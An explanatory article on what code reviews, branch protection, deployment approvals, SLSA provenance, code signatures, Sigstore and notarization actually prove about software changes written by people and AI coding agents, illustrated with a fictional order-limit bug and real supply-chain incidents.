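# Protected deployment pipelines: what reviews, signatures and build provenance prove about code written by people and AI agents

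## What stands between a code change and production?

A deployment pipeline is a series of automated steps that test, build, sign, publish and deploy a change to a piece of software. Production is the set of computers that serve real customers, as distinct from a programmer's laptop or a test server. Companies set up gates on the way to production, where a person or a program can stop the change. Some gates are meant to catch mistakes, since one bad line of code can take an online shop down, and others to stop attackers, who can reach everyone who runs the software if they slip code into the pipeline.

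Engineers designed these gates for human authors. A review used to involve a colleague who could answer questions about the change later, according to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog. Many changes now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run tools and can open, review or merge proposed changes. At the AI company Anthropic, the model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the production codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, more than 40% of the changes proposed in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, though a proposal is not yet production code (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Nobody has measured the industry-wide share, according to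 EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

### A limit on orders

Suppose that a company runs an online ordering service, and that one customer's broken script has begun to send it thousands of orders a minute. The company decides that no customer may place more than 100 orders a minute, and an engineer hands the job to a coding agent. The example is fictional but the job is ordinary. Kainan and Hershman use nearly the same one, a limit on requests to a service's order address, to illustrate their own proposal. Cut to its core, the agent's code reads:

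```python
limit = config.get("ORDERS_PER_MINUTE")
if limit and recent_orders(customer) >= int(limit):
    return refuse("Too many orders, try again later")
return accept(order)
```

The program reads the number 100 from its configuration, a set of values that the company keeps outside the code so that the test server and the production servers can each have their own. If the value is set, the code works. If it isn't, the first line returns an empty value, the condition in the second line is false, and the last line accepts every order without an error message or a log entry.

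The value exists on the test server but not in production. A more cautious author would have made the program exit at startup if the value was missing, or use a default of 100.

### From an edit to a merge

The agent works in a repository, which holds the project's files and their history. It creates its own branch, a parallel line of work, and leaves the main branch, which the company releases from, unchanged. It saves its edits on its own branch as a commit, a recorded snapshot of the files with an author, a date and a short message. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can discuss, check and approve before it joins a shared branch.

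On GitHub, each pull request has a page where reviewers find a description, comments, a list of the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a merge box shows what still blocks the merge, such as a missing review or check. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a further tab for alerts from code scanning, in which a program searches the change for security flaws.

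Many of the automated checks are tests, small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. The agent's test for the limit sets `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE` to 5, sends six orders and confirms that the service refuses the sixth. The test passes, but nobody has written one that removes the value, so no check runs the case in which the limit disappears.

A second engineer now opens the pull request, reads four tidy lines, sees that the checks passed and approves. A careful reviewer might ask what happens when `limit` is empty, but there is little in the diff to raise the question, because it shows only the files that changed and the production configuration did not.

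The reviewer approved a particular revision of the pull request. If the agent then adds another commit, that commit becomes the pull request's latest revision, called the head commit, and the reviewer may never have seen it. How the platform handles this depends on branch protection, a set of rules that block merging into a branch until the pull request meets stated conditions. These can include passing checks and approval from a required reviewer, a person or team whose consent is needed under the rules. Once the conditions are met, a person or an agent with the right permission merges the pull request, and the four lines become part of the main branch.

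### From a merge to a running service

The reviewer read source code, but customers will use an artifact, which is the built file that a company ships. An artifact can be a package, an installer or, in this case, a container image, which bundles the program with the other software it needs to run.

The build turns one into the other. The specification of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard that grades how organizations control and record builds and source changes, breaks the process into steps:

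1. A person, or an event such as the merge, starts the build and supplies its parameters.
2. The build platform reads the parameters, fetches the first inputs and prepares an environment for the work.
3. The project's own build steps run in that environment. They may fetch more inputs, and they produce one or more artifacts.
4. On platforms that meet the standard's higher levels, the platform itself then issues a record of the whole process.

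The inputs include dependencies, which are packages the project takes from elsewhere. The finished image may therefore contain the agent's four lines alongside a lot of code that nobody at the company has reviewed.

Next the pipeline signs the image, which attaches a cryptographic mark to it, and publishes it to a registry, a server from which other machines download artifacts. The company can require one more approval by making production a protected environment, where deployment jobs can't run or access secrets until the deployment satisfies the environment's rules. An operations engineer sees that the release has been reviewed, tested and signed, and approves it. The production servers download the image, check the signature and start it. The ordering service now runs the new code, which has no limit on orders.

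Nobody attacked anything in this story. Attackers have, however, broken in at many points along the same path, and SLSA lists cases:

- **Writing and review.** A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a commit that redirected funds to the contractor.
- **The repository.** An attacker took over the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious commits.
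- **The build.** At the software company SolarWinds, an attacker altered the build platform so that it added malicious code during each build.
- **Publication.** An attacker with leaked credentials uploaded a malicious file to the storage from which customers of Codecov, a maker of testing tools, downloaded its software.

Even a perfect source review would not have stopped the SolarWinds and Codecov attacks, because customers ran code that differed from what a reviewer would have read. Catching such a change requires a way to show that the file customers run is the one somebody vouched for at the start of the pipeline.

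### Digests and signatures

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, the file's digest. The same bytes always give the same digest. A change to a single byte gives a completely different one, as in this schematic pair with made-up, shortened digests:

| File contents | Digest |
|---|---|
| `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE=100` | `7c41e09b…` |
| `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE=900` | `d20f8a36…` |

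SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit digests, which allows about 10^77 different values. Two files could in principle share a digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair, so a digest can be used to identify a file. A production server can compute the digest of an image it has downloaded and compare it with the one the build platform recorded, without needing a second copy of the image.

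The comparison is reliable only if the recorded digest is authentic. An attacker who can replace a file on a download server can often also replace the digest published next to it. A public-key signature lets recipients check that the digest came from the right party.

The signer first generates two linked keys. The private key, *sk*, stays secret, and the public key, *pk*, goes to anyone who wants it. To sign a file *m*, the signer computes its digest *H(m)* and combines that with the private key:

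σ = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*)

The result, σ, is the signature, and it travels with the file. A recipient who holds a file *m′* computes *H(m′)* and runs a check with the public key:

Verify(*pk*, *H(m′)*, σ)

The check succeeds only if *m′* has the digest that the signer signed and the signature came from the matching private key. Changing a single byte of *m′* makes the check fail. The public key is enough to check a signature but gives no practical help in forging one. Signing does not encrypt the file, so anyone can still read it.

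When the ordering service's image passes the production servers' signature check, this shows that the holder of the company's key signed exactly these bytes. The check would succeed even if the holder had never looked at the code. In an automated pipeline, the holder is often a program that signs whatever the build produces.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about an artifact or a step in its production. It identifies the artifact by its digest and makes claims about it. Build provenance is an attestation that names the build platform, source and parameters used to produce an artifact. Editing an attestation after it is signed makes the signature invalid, but the signature can't reveal a false claim that the signer included from the start. According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the content, but not that its claims are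 true or that nothing relevant was left out.

### Four meanings of "trusted"

A company that calls a release "trusted" may have any of four things in mind:

- **Integrity:** are these the intended bytes?
- **Provenance:** where did they come from?
- **Authorization:** who allowed them?
- **Behavior:** what will the software do when it runs, over all the inputs and conditions it may meet?

A release can pass one check and fail another. The SushiSwap commit was in the project's real repository, so a record of its origin would have been accurate, but no second person had approved it. SLSA suggests that a two-person review could have caught it. The malicious Codecov file reached users exactly as the attacker had uploaded it, so comparing the download with the stored copy would have shown no difference. Build provenance would have exposed it, because the file did not come from the expected build.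 The ordering service's image does not do what it is supposed to do, even though it has the right bytes, a known origin and two approvals.

Sources differ in what they mean by "integrity", and SLSA uses the word broadly. Its "source integrity" includes a requirement that the producer followed all the expected processes, which covers authorization, and its "build integrity" requires that a package come from the correct sources, which covers provenance. Using "integrity" only to mean that the bytes are the same makes it easier to see which gate establishes which fact.

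| Gate | What it establishes | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The code gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Behavior, for those inputs |
| Review of the pull request | An account with the right to approve did so | Authorization; behavior, as far as the reviewer thought it through |
| Branch protection | The merge met the stated conditions | Authorization |
| Digest comparison | Two files are identical | Integrity |
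| Code signature | The holder of a key signed exactly these bytes | Integrity; provenance, as far as the key identifies its holder |
| Build provenance | According to the signer, a named platform built this artifact from this source | Provenance |
| Deployment approval | An account with the right to approve let the release into production | Authorization |

Only the tests and the reviewer check how the code behaves, and both check only some of its behavior. The test for the order limit tried one value of the setting, and the reviewer considered as many cases as time and attention allowed. The later gates don't check behavior, so any fault the tests and reviewer miss passes through them. According to the SLSA specification, its levels do not show whether developers followed secure coding practices, and it does not address organizations that deliberately produce malicious software.

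More automated checks would not easily fill the gap. A program can confirm that a record names an owner or mentions a human review by comparing fields. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that such a check does not cover whether a change matches a requirement written in prose. An example of such a requirement is "no more than 100 orders a minute from one customer".

Even a test of the finished image on the test server would have missed the fault. The test server and the production servers run the same image, with the same digest and signature. Only the test server enforces the limit, because enforcement depends on a configuration value that is in neither the image nor the commit.

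## What do required reviewers and protected environments enforce?

The order limit passed two human approvals, one before the merge and one before the deployment. GitHub enforces these separately, with branch protection controlling what may enter the main branch and deployment protection rules controlling which jobs may run against a protected environment. Many of the stricter options for both are off until an administrator turns them on, so two companies that both "require review" may enforce quite different rules.

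### What a merge needs

An administrator can protect a branch with a branch protection rule or with a ruleset, the newer method, which GitHub now recommends. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Both methods are free for public repositories but require a paid plan for private ones.

The basic rule requires every change to go through a pull request. On its own, it doesn't require anyone to approve the pull request, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. The administrator sets the number of required approvals separately, and an approval counts only if it comes from an account with permission to change the repository (write permission). An administrator can also let Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, supply an approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

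A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge until they approve it. If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the review. The setting described in GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) limits dismissal to chosen people, teams and apps.

Other rules depend on which files a change touches. A file named CODEOWNERS assigns parts of the repository to people or teams, and an administrator can require an owner's approval for changes to those parts. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, so listing the payments team and the security team as joint owners doesn't ensure that both review a change. To ensure that, a company needs the rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), which can require, for instance, two reviews from the security team for every change to authentication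 files. A ruleset can name up to 15 teams and require up to ten approvals from each. If the required number is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request for information only.

These rules apply based on file path. If the ordering company had required its operations team to approve every change to a configuration file, the rule would not have applied to the agent's pull request, which changed program code but no configuration. Someone on that team might have known that production had no value for `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE`.

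An administrator can also make automated checks a condition of merging. GitHub accepts a required check if its result is successful, skipped or neutral, so a skipped check doesn't block the merge. By default, any person or program with write permission can set the result of any check. An administrator can instead require the result to come from a specific app, and GitHub then refuses the merge if it came from anyone else.

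Test results can go out of date. Suppose one pull request renames the function `recent_orders` while the agent's pull request still uses the old name. Each passes its tests alone, but the service breaks once both are in the main branch. GitHub's "strict" option for required checks, which is the default, prevents this by making the author update the branch with the latest main branch before merging. The "loose" option doesn't require that update, so it needs fewer builds but can let this kind of break through.

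A merge queue automatically combines each pull request with the latest main branch and the pull requests ahead of it in the queue, then tests the result. GitHub can merge several queued pull requests as a group, and a setting described in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* determines whether each of them must pass or only the last commit, which combines them all. If only the last commit must pass, a change that fails its tests can enter the main branch together with another change that fixes it.

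### When a commit arrives after the approval

Suppose the ordering company requires one approval. The reviewer approves the agent's four lines, revision A, at 10:00. At 10:20 the agent pushes another commit to GitHub. This commit, B, exempts every customer whose name begins with "test" from the limit. Whether the approval still counts depends on an optional setting that dismisses stale approvals, meaning those given before a later change.

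| Time | Event | Dismissal off | Dismissal on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The reviewer approves A | The approval counts | The approval counts |
| 10:20 | The agent pushes B | The approval still counts | GitHub dismisses the approval |
| 10:25 | The tests pass on B | The pull request can merge | The pull request still lacks an approval |
| 10:30 | A colleague tries to merge | B enters the main branch | GitHub refuses the merge until someone approves again |

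If stale approvals aren't dismissed, the company's history shows an approved pull request with passing tests, even though no second person has seen the exemption. This can happen by accident, but an attacker can also exploit it. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes a "just-in-time attack" in which someone adds dangerous code just before the merge.

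When dismissal of stale approvals is on, GitHub stores the diff at the time of approval and dismisses the approval if the diff changes. A new commit usually causes the change, but merging a related pull request into the main branch can also change the diff.

Another option requires someone other than the account that made the most recent push to approve that push. This option and the dismissal of earlier approvals differ most on pull requests with several reviewers. If two people have approved a pull request and someone then pushes a new commit, dismissal makes both of them approve again, while the most-recent-push rule keeps their approvals and requires one new approval. GitHub presents this rule as a compromise for complex pull requests and considers dismissal safer for anyone worried that a contributor might "hijack" an approved one.

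GitHub has changed what it counts as an approved change, closing several gaps at once (GitHub, 2023). Previously, a user could create a merge commit locally, add unreviewed changes to it and push it to a protected branch. GitHub accepted the commit as long as it named the right parent commits. GitHub now accepts a manually created merge commit only if its contents exactly match the one GitHub would have generated, though this applies only if one of the two options above is on. GitHub also used to add up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit and target branch, so a change could merge even if no single pull request had enough approvals. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

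### Who can skip the rules

By default, a branch protection rule doesn't apply to the repository's administrators or to anyone whose role includes permission to bypass it. Unless the company turns on a separate setting that holds them to the same conditions, an administrator can merge the agent's change without approval, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's credentials.

A ruleset's bypass list can include roles, teams and apps that are allowed to skip its rules. GitHub (2026) added individual users, so a company can now list a single service account, which is an account used by a program. In an ordinary bypass, the actor deliberately chooses to skip the rules, and this leaves a prominent trace in the audit records. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced the exemption, under which GitHub silently skips the rules for the chosen actor. GitHub intends it for trusted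 automation that makes many changes, such as a program that moves code between repositories.

An auditor therefore can't tell from today's settings alone whether review was compulsory for a particular merge, because the settings may have been different at the time and the account that merged may have been exempt. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard* (2026) offers some help by charting how often changes passed, failed or bypassed the rules and listing the accounts that bypassed them most.

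### What a deployment needs

Code changes don't reach customers until a deployment job runs. On GitHub, a job is part of a workflow, an automated sequence defined by a file in the repository. A job that references an environment, such as `production`, must satisfy that environment's rules before it starts.

An administrator can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers for an environment, but only one of them needs to approve a deployment, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. Adding names to the list therefore makes approval easier to get. These reviewers need only read access to the repository, whereas an approval before a merge counts only if the reviewer has write access. They can also approve deployments they started themselves, unless the administrator has turned on the option that prevents self-review.

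The administrator can delay deployments by up to 30 days, or restrict which branches may deploy. The "protected branches only" option lets every branch deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules.

Approval also controls access to the environment's secrets, the passwords and keys that a job uses to reach the production servers. A job can't read them until a reviewer approves it and it has satisfied any other rules, and then it can read all of them. An attacker who can start a deployment job but can't get it approved therefore never receives the production keys.

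The protection is weaker if the company runs the jobs on its own machines, known as self-hosted runners. GitHub warns that workflows on these machines don't run in an isolated container, even if they use environments. A malicious program left behind by an earlier job could therefore copy the secrets of a later approved job.

If a workflow refers to an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub normally creates it with no rules and no secrets, according to GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment*. Anyone who can edit a workflow can cause this, by accident or on purpose. For example, a job that names `prodution` instead of `production` would start without approval. It couldn't read the production environment's secrets, but it could still deploy if the company had stored the production key in the repository's secrets. The approval rule therefore protects production only if the company keeps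 that key out of the repository's secrets.

To decide whether a job triggered by a pull request comes from a permitted branch, GitHub used to check the pull request's own branch, which the contributor controls. Since 8 December 2025, it has checked the reference the job runs on (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). The change was meant to stop such jobs from unintentionally reaching an environment's secrets.

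By default, administrators can force a waiting deployment to proceed. GitHub (2023) introduced this power as a "break glass" measure for emergencies. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the administrator chooses the environments, enters a comment and starts all the waiting jobs. A company can turn this power off for individual environments.

On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and wait timers for deployments work only in public repositories. A company with private code on the Team plan can require approval before a merge, but it needs GitHub Enterprise to require approval before a deployment. If someone on the Free plan makes a public repository private, GitHub ignores its existing environment rules until the repository is public again.

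### How GitLab's defaults differ

GitLab, a rival platform, has similar rules under different names and with different defaults. It calls a pull request a "merge request". The approval settings in *Merge request approval settings* and the deployment rules in *Deployment approvals* both require a paid tier, Premium or Ultimate. An archived edition of *Deployment approvals* gives the default for approving one's own deployment.

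| Situation | GitHub's default | GitLab's default |
|---|---|---|
| New changes arrive after an approval | The approval stays | GitLab removes the approval |
| The person who started a deployment wants to approve it | Allowed, if that person is a listed reviewer | Not allowed |
| A deployment has several required approvals | Not possible with the built-in rule, as one approval is enough | The deployment waits for all of them |

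GitLab is stricter on each of these points, but it also has gaps. By default, the author of a merge request can't approve it, but can override this by editing the approval rules for that request, unless the company has locked them. People who add commits to someone else's merge request can approve it by default. A company can forbid this, but a colleague can undo the restriction by rebasing the branch, or replaying its commits on top of a newer version of the main branch. Rebasing records the colleague as the committer, so the original committer may then be able to approve the changes.

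### SLSA's Source Track

Outsiders can't see how a company has configured GitHub or GitLab, so the settings are of little use to them. Version 1.2 of SLSA, the current version, added a Source Track to address this. SLSA's *Source* defines the track's four levels of control over source code, each of which adds requirements to the one below. The platform that hosts the code issues signed statements of the level each revision meets.

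| Level | What it adds | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organization keeps its code in a version control system such as Git | Exactly which revision they are using |
| 2 | The platform preserves the history of each branch and records how every new revision came about | Who made each change, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organization's own technical controls on chosen branches | That the controls the organization describes were in force |
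| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch | That no single person could change the code alone |

An organization can reach Level 3 without requiring review, because it chooses its own controls. A rule that tests must pass is enough if the platform enforces it and the organization documents what it means. Controls must also be continuous. If the organization turns one off, even for an afternoon, and changes the main branch during that time, it has to establish the control again from a later revision. The levels don't cover code that was there before the organization adopted them.

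The two trusted persons at level 4 can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author isn't trusted, such as an outside volunteer. An early version of SLSA gives one reason for the second reviewer, which is that a person could otherwise propose a change from one account and approve it from another. The review must cover the final revision, so approval of one revision doesn't extend to a later one. Approval also applies only to one context, such as a specific branch of a repository, and the platform must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. The specification recommends but doesn't require that reviewers consider at least the security-relevant properties of the code.

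To meet SLSA's review requirement on GitHub, a company would have to demand a new approval after each new commit and stop its administrators from bypassing the rule. It would also have to check who controls each account, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized, while GitHub's rule counts approvals from accounts with write permission. SLSA does let an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. Its example is Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to dependencies.

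The platform's signed statements are of two kinds. Source provenance is the detailed evidence, such as a record of a code review, of how the people involved logged in, or of test results. SLSA leaves its format to each platform, because platforms work in different ways. The summary attestation has a fixed format and gives the overall verdict on a revision. For the ordering service, with made-up values and simplified field names, it might contain:

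```text
revision:    4be1c07a… (on the main branch)
repository:  ordering-service
verifier:    the company's code-hosting platform
time:        2026-12-01 10:42
result:      PASSED
level:       SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3
```

The summary doesn't name reviewers or describe their reviews, so anyone who wants those details has to obtain the source provenance. The specification lists permitted level values only up to 3, although the track has a fourth level. A company can add its own claims to the summary if they begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`, but it alone decides what they mean.

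### What an approval record proves

When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub stores the account, the verdict, the time, the commit identifier and the account's relationship to the repository, such as "collaborator". If the company required an approval, dismissed stale approvals and allowed no exceptions, a merged pull request shows that an account with write permission approved the merged revision at the recorded time. An investigator can use this record to find whom to ask about a change. These settings also prevent an outsider who steals one programmer's password from merging code with that account alone.

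The approval record doesn't show who was at the keyboard. GitLab can reduce this uncertainty by requiring reviewers to re-enter their password before they approve, an option it offers partly for companies that need a legally recognized electronic signature. Someone who has stolen the password can still approve, and so can a program that holds it.

The record also doesn't show whether anyone read the change. It would look the same if the reviewer had approved the change without opening it. An approval five seconds after a push of 2,000 lines can't reflect a careful reading, but a gap of three hours may only mean that the reviewer was away. Experiments and surveys can study how well reviewers read in practice, but no platform setting can establish it.

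A reviewer who reads every line may still misunderstand the change, as happened with the order limit. An early version of SLSA's *Source integrity threats* excludes from its scope reviewers who collude with the author and authors who trick the reviewer with code that only looks harmless. It treats the agreement of two trusted people as a "proxy" for what the software's producer intends.

Approval doesn't require the reviewer to run the code either. GitHub can block a merge until the change has deployed successfully to a test environment, which at least shows that the deployment job finished. The order limit would have met that condition.

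The approval before deployment is weaker evidence about the code than the approval before the merge. The reviewer approves a job in a workflow and needs only read access to the repository. The operations engineer who released the order limit may have approved the deployment for good reasons, such as a quiet hour and a colleague on call, without opening the pull request.

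## What does a code signature prove?

Customers usually can't see approval records, which stay on the code-hosting platform, but they receive a code signature along with the file. Suppose the ordering company also makes a desktop program that shopkeepers download to print incoming orders. The company signs each release so that a shopkeeper's computer can recognize it.

### From the finished file to the user's machine

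1. **Digest.** The company's pipeline computes *H(m)*, the digest of the finished installer *m*.
2. **Signature.** A device that holds the company's private key computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*).
3. **Certificate and timestamp.** The pipeline attaches a certificate, which links the company's name to its public key, and a timestamp, which shows when the signature existed.
4. **Verification.** The shopkeeper's computer receives a file *m′*, computes its digest and checks the signature, the certificate and the timestamp.

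Without the certificate, an attacker could replace the installer, sign the replacement with a new key and supply the matching public key, and the check would succeed. A certificate authority is an organization that checks a publisher's identity and then signs a certificate linking the publisher's name to a public key. Operating systems come with a list of authorities that their makers trust. The shopkeeper's computer accepts the company's certificate if it can follow a chain of signatures from that certificate to an authority on the list.

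The *Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software makers, set out what an authority must check before issuing a certificate. An individual publisher, for example, must supply government photo identification, and the authority must confirm that the request came from that person. The certificate identifies only the publisher, so the authority can issue it without seeing the software it will be used to sign.

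Code-signing certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 460 days, down from 39 months. To keep an installer usable after the certificate expires, the company sends the digest of its signature to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the current time and signs the result. A computer can then still verify in 2030 that the company signed the installer while the certificate was valid. The timestamp doesn't show when anyone wrote or built the code.

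### What follows from a successful check

The central calculation on the shopkeeper's computer is:

Verify(*pk*, *H(m′)*, σ) = true

| Statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| The file matches what the signer signed, byte for byte | Yes |
| A person or program used the matching private key | Yes |
| The key belongs to the named publisher | Only if the certificate authority did its job |
| The signature existed by a certain date | Only with a reliable timestamp |
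| The publisher meant to release this file | No, as an intruder may have used the key |
| Someone reviewed the code | No |
| The file came from a particular source revision | No, this takes build provenance |
| The file is the newest version | No |
| The program is safe to run | No |

Verifying a code signature identifies only the key that made it. The US standards institute NIST (2018) says that a signature also identifies who controlled the code at signing, but only if the system is securely implemented. In 2020, SolarWinds signed files that contained an attacker's code, and the signatures were valid.

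A signature can also show other things, depending on when its owner uses the key. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, builds packages on its own machines from source code uploaded by vetted packagers, then signs the result. Its signature is good evidence that Debian built the package. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that registries for programming languages generally accept finished files from anyone with an account. Such a registry's signature shows only that the package's bytes match the upload, and the registry will sign a release uploaded with a stolen token just as it signs a genuine one. For container images from Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers, the signature shows that an image went through the project's official promotion process. It doesn't show how the image was built or from what source, according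 to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026).

### The attacks that signing stops

An attacker who breaks into the download server can add malicious code to the installer but can't sign the result without the company's private key, so the shopkeeper's computer rejects it.

This protection matters most when a file passes through many intermediaries. Companies often download packages through an internal cache, public registries copy their files to mirrors, and some secure sites bring software in on a removable disk. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a registry's own protections, such as strict login rules, don't automatically extend to copies elsewhere. Users can verify the original publisher's signature just as well on a copy from a hostile mirror.

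An encrypted connection to the mirror wouldn't help, because it protects the file only between the mirror and the user. A previously recorded digest would reveal a later change, but *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a digest can't establish that the recorded bytes were the right ones to begin with.

Signing also stops impostors who publish under someone else's name, if the user's software checks for the expected signer. An attacker can register a company with a similar name and obtain a genuine certificate for it, so a program that accepts any valid signature would accept the attacker's.

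A mirror can still serve last year's release, with a security flaw the company has since fixed, because the old signature remains valid. Preventing this requires a separate signed and dated statement of which version is current. The Update Framework, a widely used design for software updates, provides one.

### A long-lived company key

Traditionally, the company signs many releases with one key. Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep such keys in certified hardware, either their own or a cloud provider's. The hardware is designed to sign without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the build server therefore can't easily copy the key, but may be able to send the hardware a malicious file's digest and get a valid signature back.

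The shopkeeper has to trust the company to control its key. They also have to trust every certificate authority on the computer's list, because any of them could issue a certificate in the company's name. Intermediate authorities issue certificates on behalf of a listed one, and in October 2026 researchers showed that anyone could recover the private keys of eight of them at the Indian company eMudhra. One key should have been a random 384-bit number but was the number four, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

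Two of the eight authorities were for code signing, so an attacker could have made malware appear to come from a trusted publisher (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*). An attacker with the keys could have issued new certificates even if, as eMudhra said, none of the eight had issued any to customers. The disclosure page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) dates the weakness to April 2025, a year and a half before the major browsers and operating systems blocked the certificates.

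Misuse of a company's own key can also go unnoticed for a long time. Cloud services that store keys must log when the keys are used, but outsiders can't see those logs. They usually learn of a problem when someone finds malware with the company's signature on it and reports it to the certificate authority. The authority must begin investigating within 24 hours. It must revoke the certificate within 24 hours of having evidence that someone stole the key, or reasonable assurance that someone used the certificate to sign malware. It may take longer if an operating-system maker or similar supplier asks for a delay because immediate revocation would cause widespread disruption.

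Revoking a certificate could disable every program the company has ever signed with it. To avoid this, the authority can set a revocation date in the past, and software should go on accepting files with an earlier timestamp. Suppose that the authority learns of an intrusion on 20 May and concludes that it began on 10 May:

| Timestamp | File | Result after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Genuine release | Accepted |
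| 9 May | Malware that the investigation missed | Accepted |
| 12 May | Malware | Rejected |
| 15 May | Genuine update | Rejected until the company signs it with a new certificate |

Revocation works only on computers that check for it. Authorities must reissue their lists of revoked certificates at least every seven days, and each list can stay valid for up to ten, so a computer with a saved copy may miss a recent revocation. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, many programs don't use revocation information at all and needed a software update to stop trusting the affected authorities.

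### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the company's long-lived key with an identity, such as an email account or a pipeline. Signing the ordering service's image would work like this:

1. The pipeline obtains an identity token, a short-lived signed statement from an identity provider such as GitHub that confirms which workflow is running.
2. The Sigstore software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
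3. Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the workflow, and adds the certificate to a public log.
4. The software signs the image's digest and records the signature in Rekor, a second public log, which returns a timestamp and proof of the entry.

The company has no key to store after that. Anyone can add entries to these logs, but altering or deleting an old entry would leave evidence that a monitoring program can find.

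A verifier makes four checks, according to a guide from the certificate-software company Evertrust. The signature must match the digest, the certificate must come from Fulcio, the verifier's policy must allow the signer's identity, and Rekor's record must show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The identity check is easy to neglect. Anyone with a suitable account can obtain a genuine Sigstore certificate, so the production servers should accept only signatures from the release workflow of the company's own repository.

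The verifier has to trust the identity provider, Sigstore's services, and the company's control of the account or pipeline. Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, according to Sigstore's *Security Model*, so anyone who steals the token can get a certificate in the victim's name. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, warns in its *security model* that publishers still need to limit who can trigger their publishing workflows. In 2026, attackers published malicious packages through stolen pipeline identities.

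Public logs make this kind of misuse easier to notice. If Fulcio issues a certificate for the ordering company's workflow when the company released nothing, the company can find the log entry and investigate. This requires someone to check the logs, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises users to monitor them for their own identities. The malicious signature passes all four checks until the company reacts.

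Fulcio's designers tried to avoid the need for revocation. A thief who copies a private key can't normally use it after the certificate expires, because the log would show that the new signature was made too late. But a malicious signature made in time remains valid, so verifiers have to block that file's digest or stop accepting the identity. In *No, not RSA-2048*, the security company Chainguard describes a bug it found involving weak keys that could get around the time limit and turn a single stolen identity token into permanent signing access.

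### What a malware scan adds

Operating-system makers can examine software before their systems accept it. Apple offers such a check, called notarization, for Mac programs distributed outside its App Store. The developer submits the program, and Apple scans it for known malware. If the scan finds none, Apple issues a "ticket" that the developer attaches to the program. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded programs, looks for the ticket when a user opens the program.

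An intact program can pass the signature check but fail the notarization check because it has no ticket. Apple's *Notarization* describes how to recognize such a program, and on a Mac that no organization manages, the user can choose to open it anyway. The signature links the program to a key, while the ticket shows that Apple scanned the program and found no known malware at the time.

The scan provides only a little evidence about how the code behaves. In a 2019 presentation, Apple described notarization as a set of automated security checks and stressed that it was not an app review. Over the previous year, 99% of submissions had received an answer within 15 minutes. Malware that nobody has identified can pass, and so can an ordinary mistake such as the missing order limit.

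Apple can also withdraw its approval of one program by issuing a revocation ticket for that program's digest. This does not affect the developer's other programs, whereas revoking a certificate affects everything signed with it after the revocation date.

### Whether anyone checks

A signature protects users only if a program checks it. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 popular package managers, the programs that download a project's dependencies, for the security company Trail of Bits. Ryan ran each one in a container and routed its downloads through a server that inserted malicious code into genuine packages. The container accepted the server's encrypted connections, so the test simulated an attacker who had taken over the real repository but not its signing keys. The attack succeeded if a sample project ran the inserted code.

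Ryan tried each package manager with and without a lockfile, a file that records which versions a project uses and often their digests. Only two package managers verified every package:

| Result | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Verified every package | Go, vcpkg |
| Verified packages if the project had a lockfile | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Needed a lockfile and extra steps | Conda, Gradle, Pip, NuGet, Pub |
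| Didn't verify with a lockfile, or had no applicable lockfile | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

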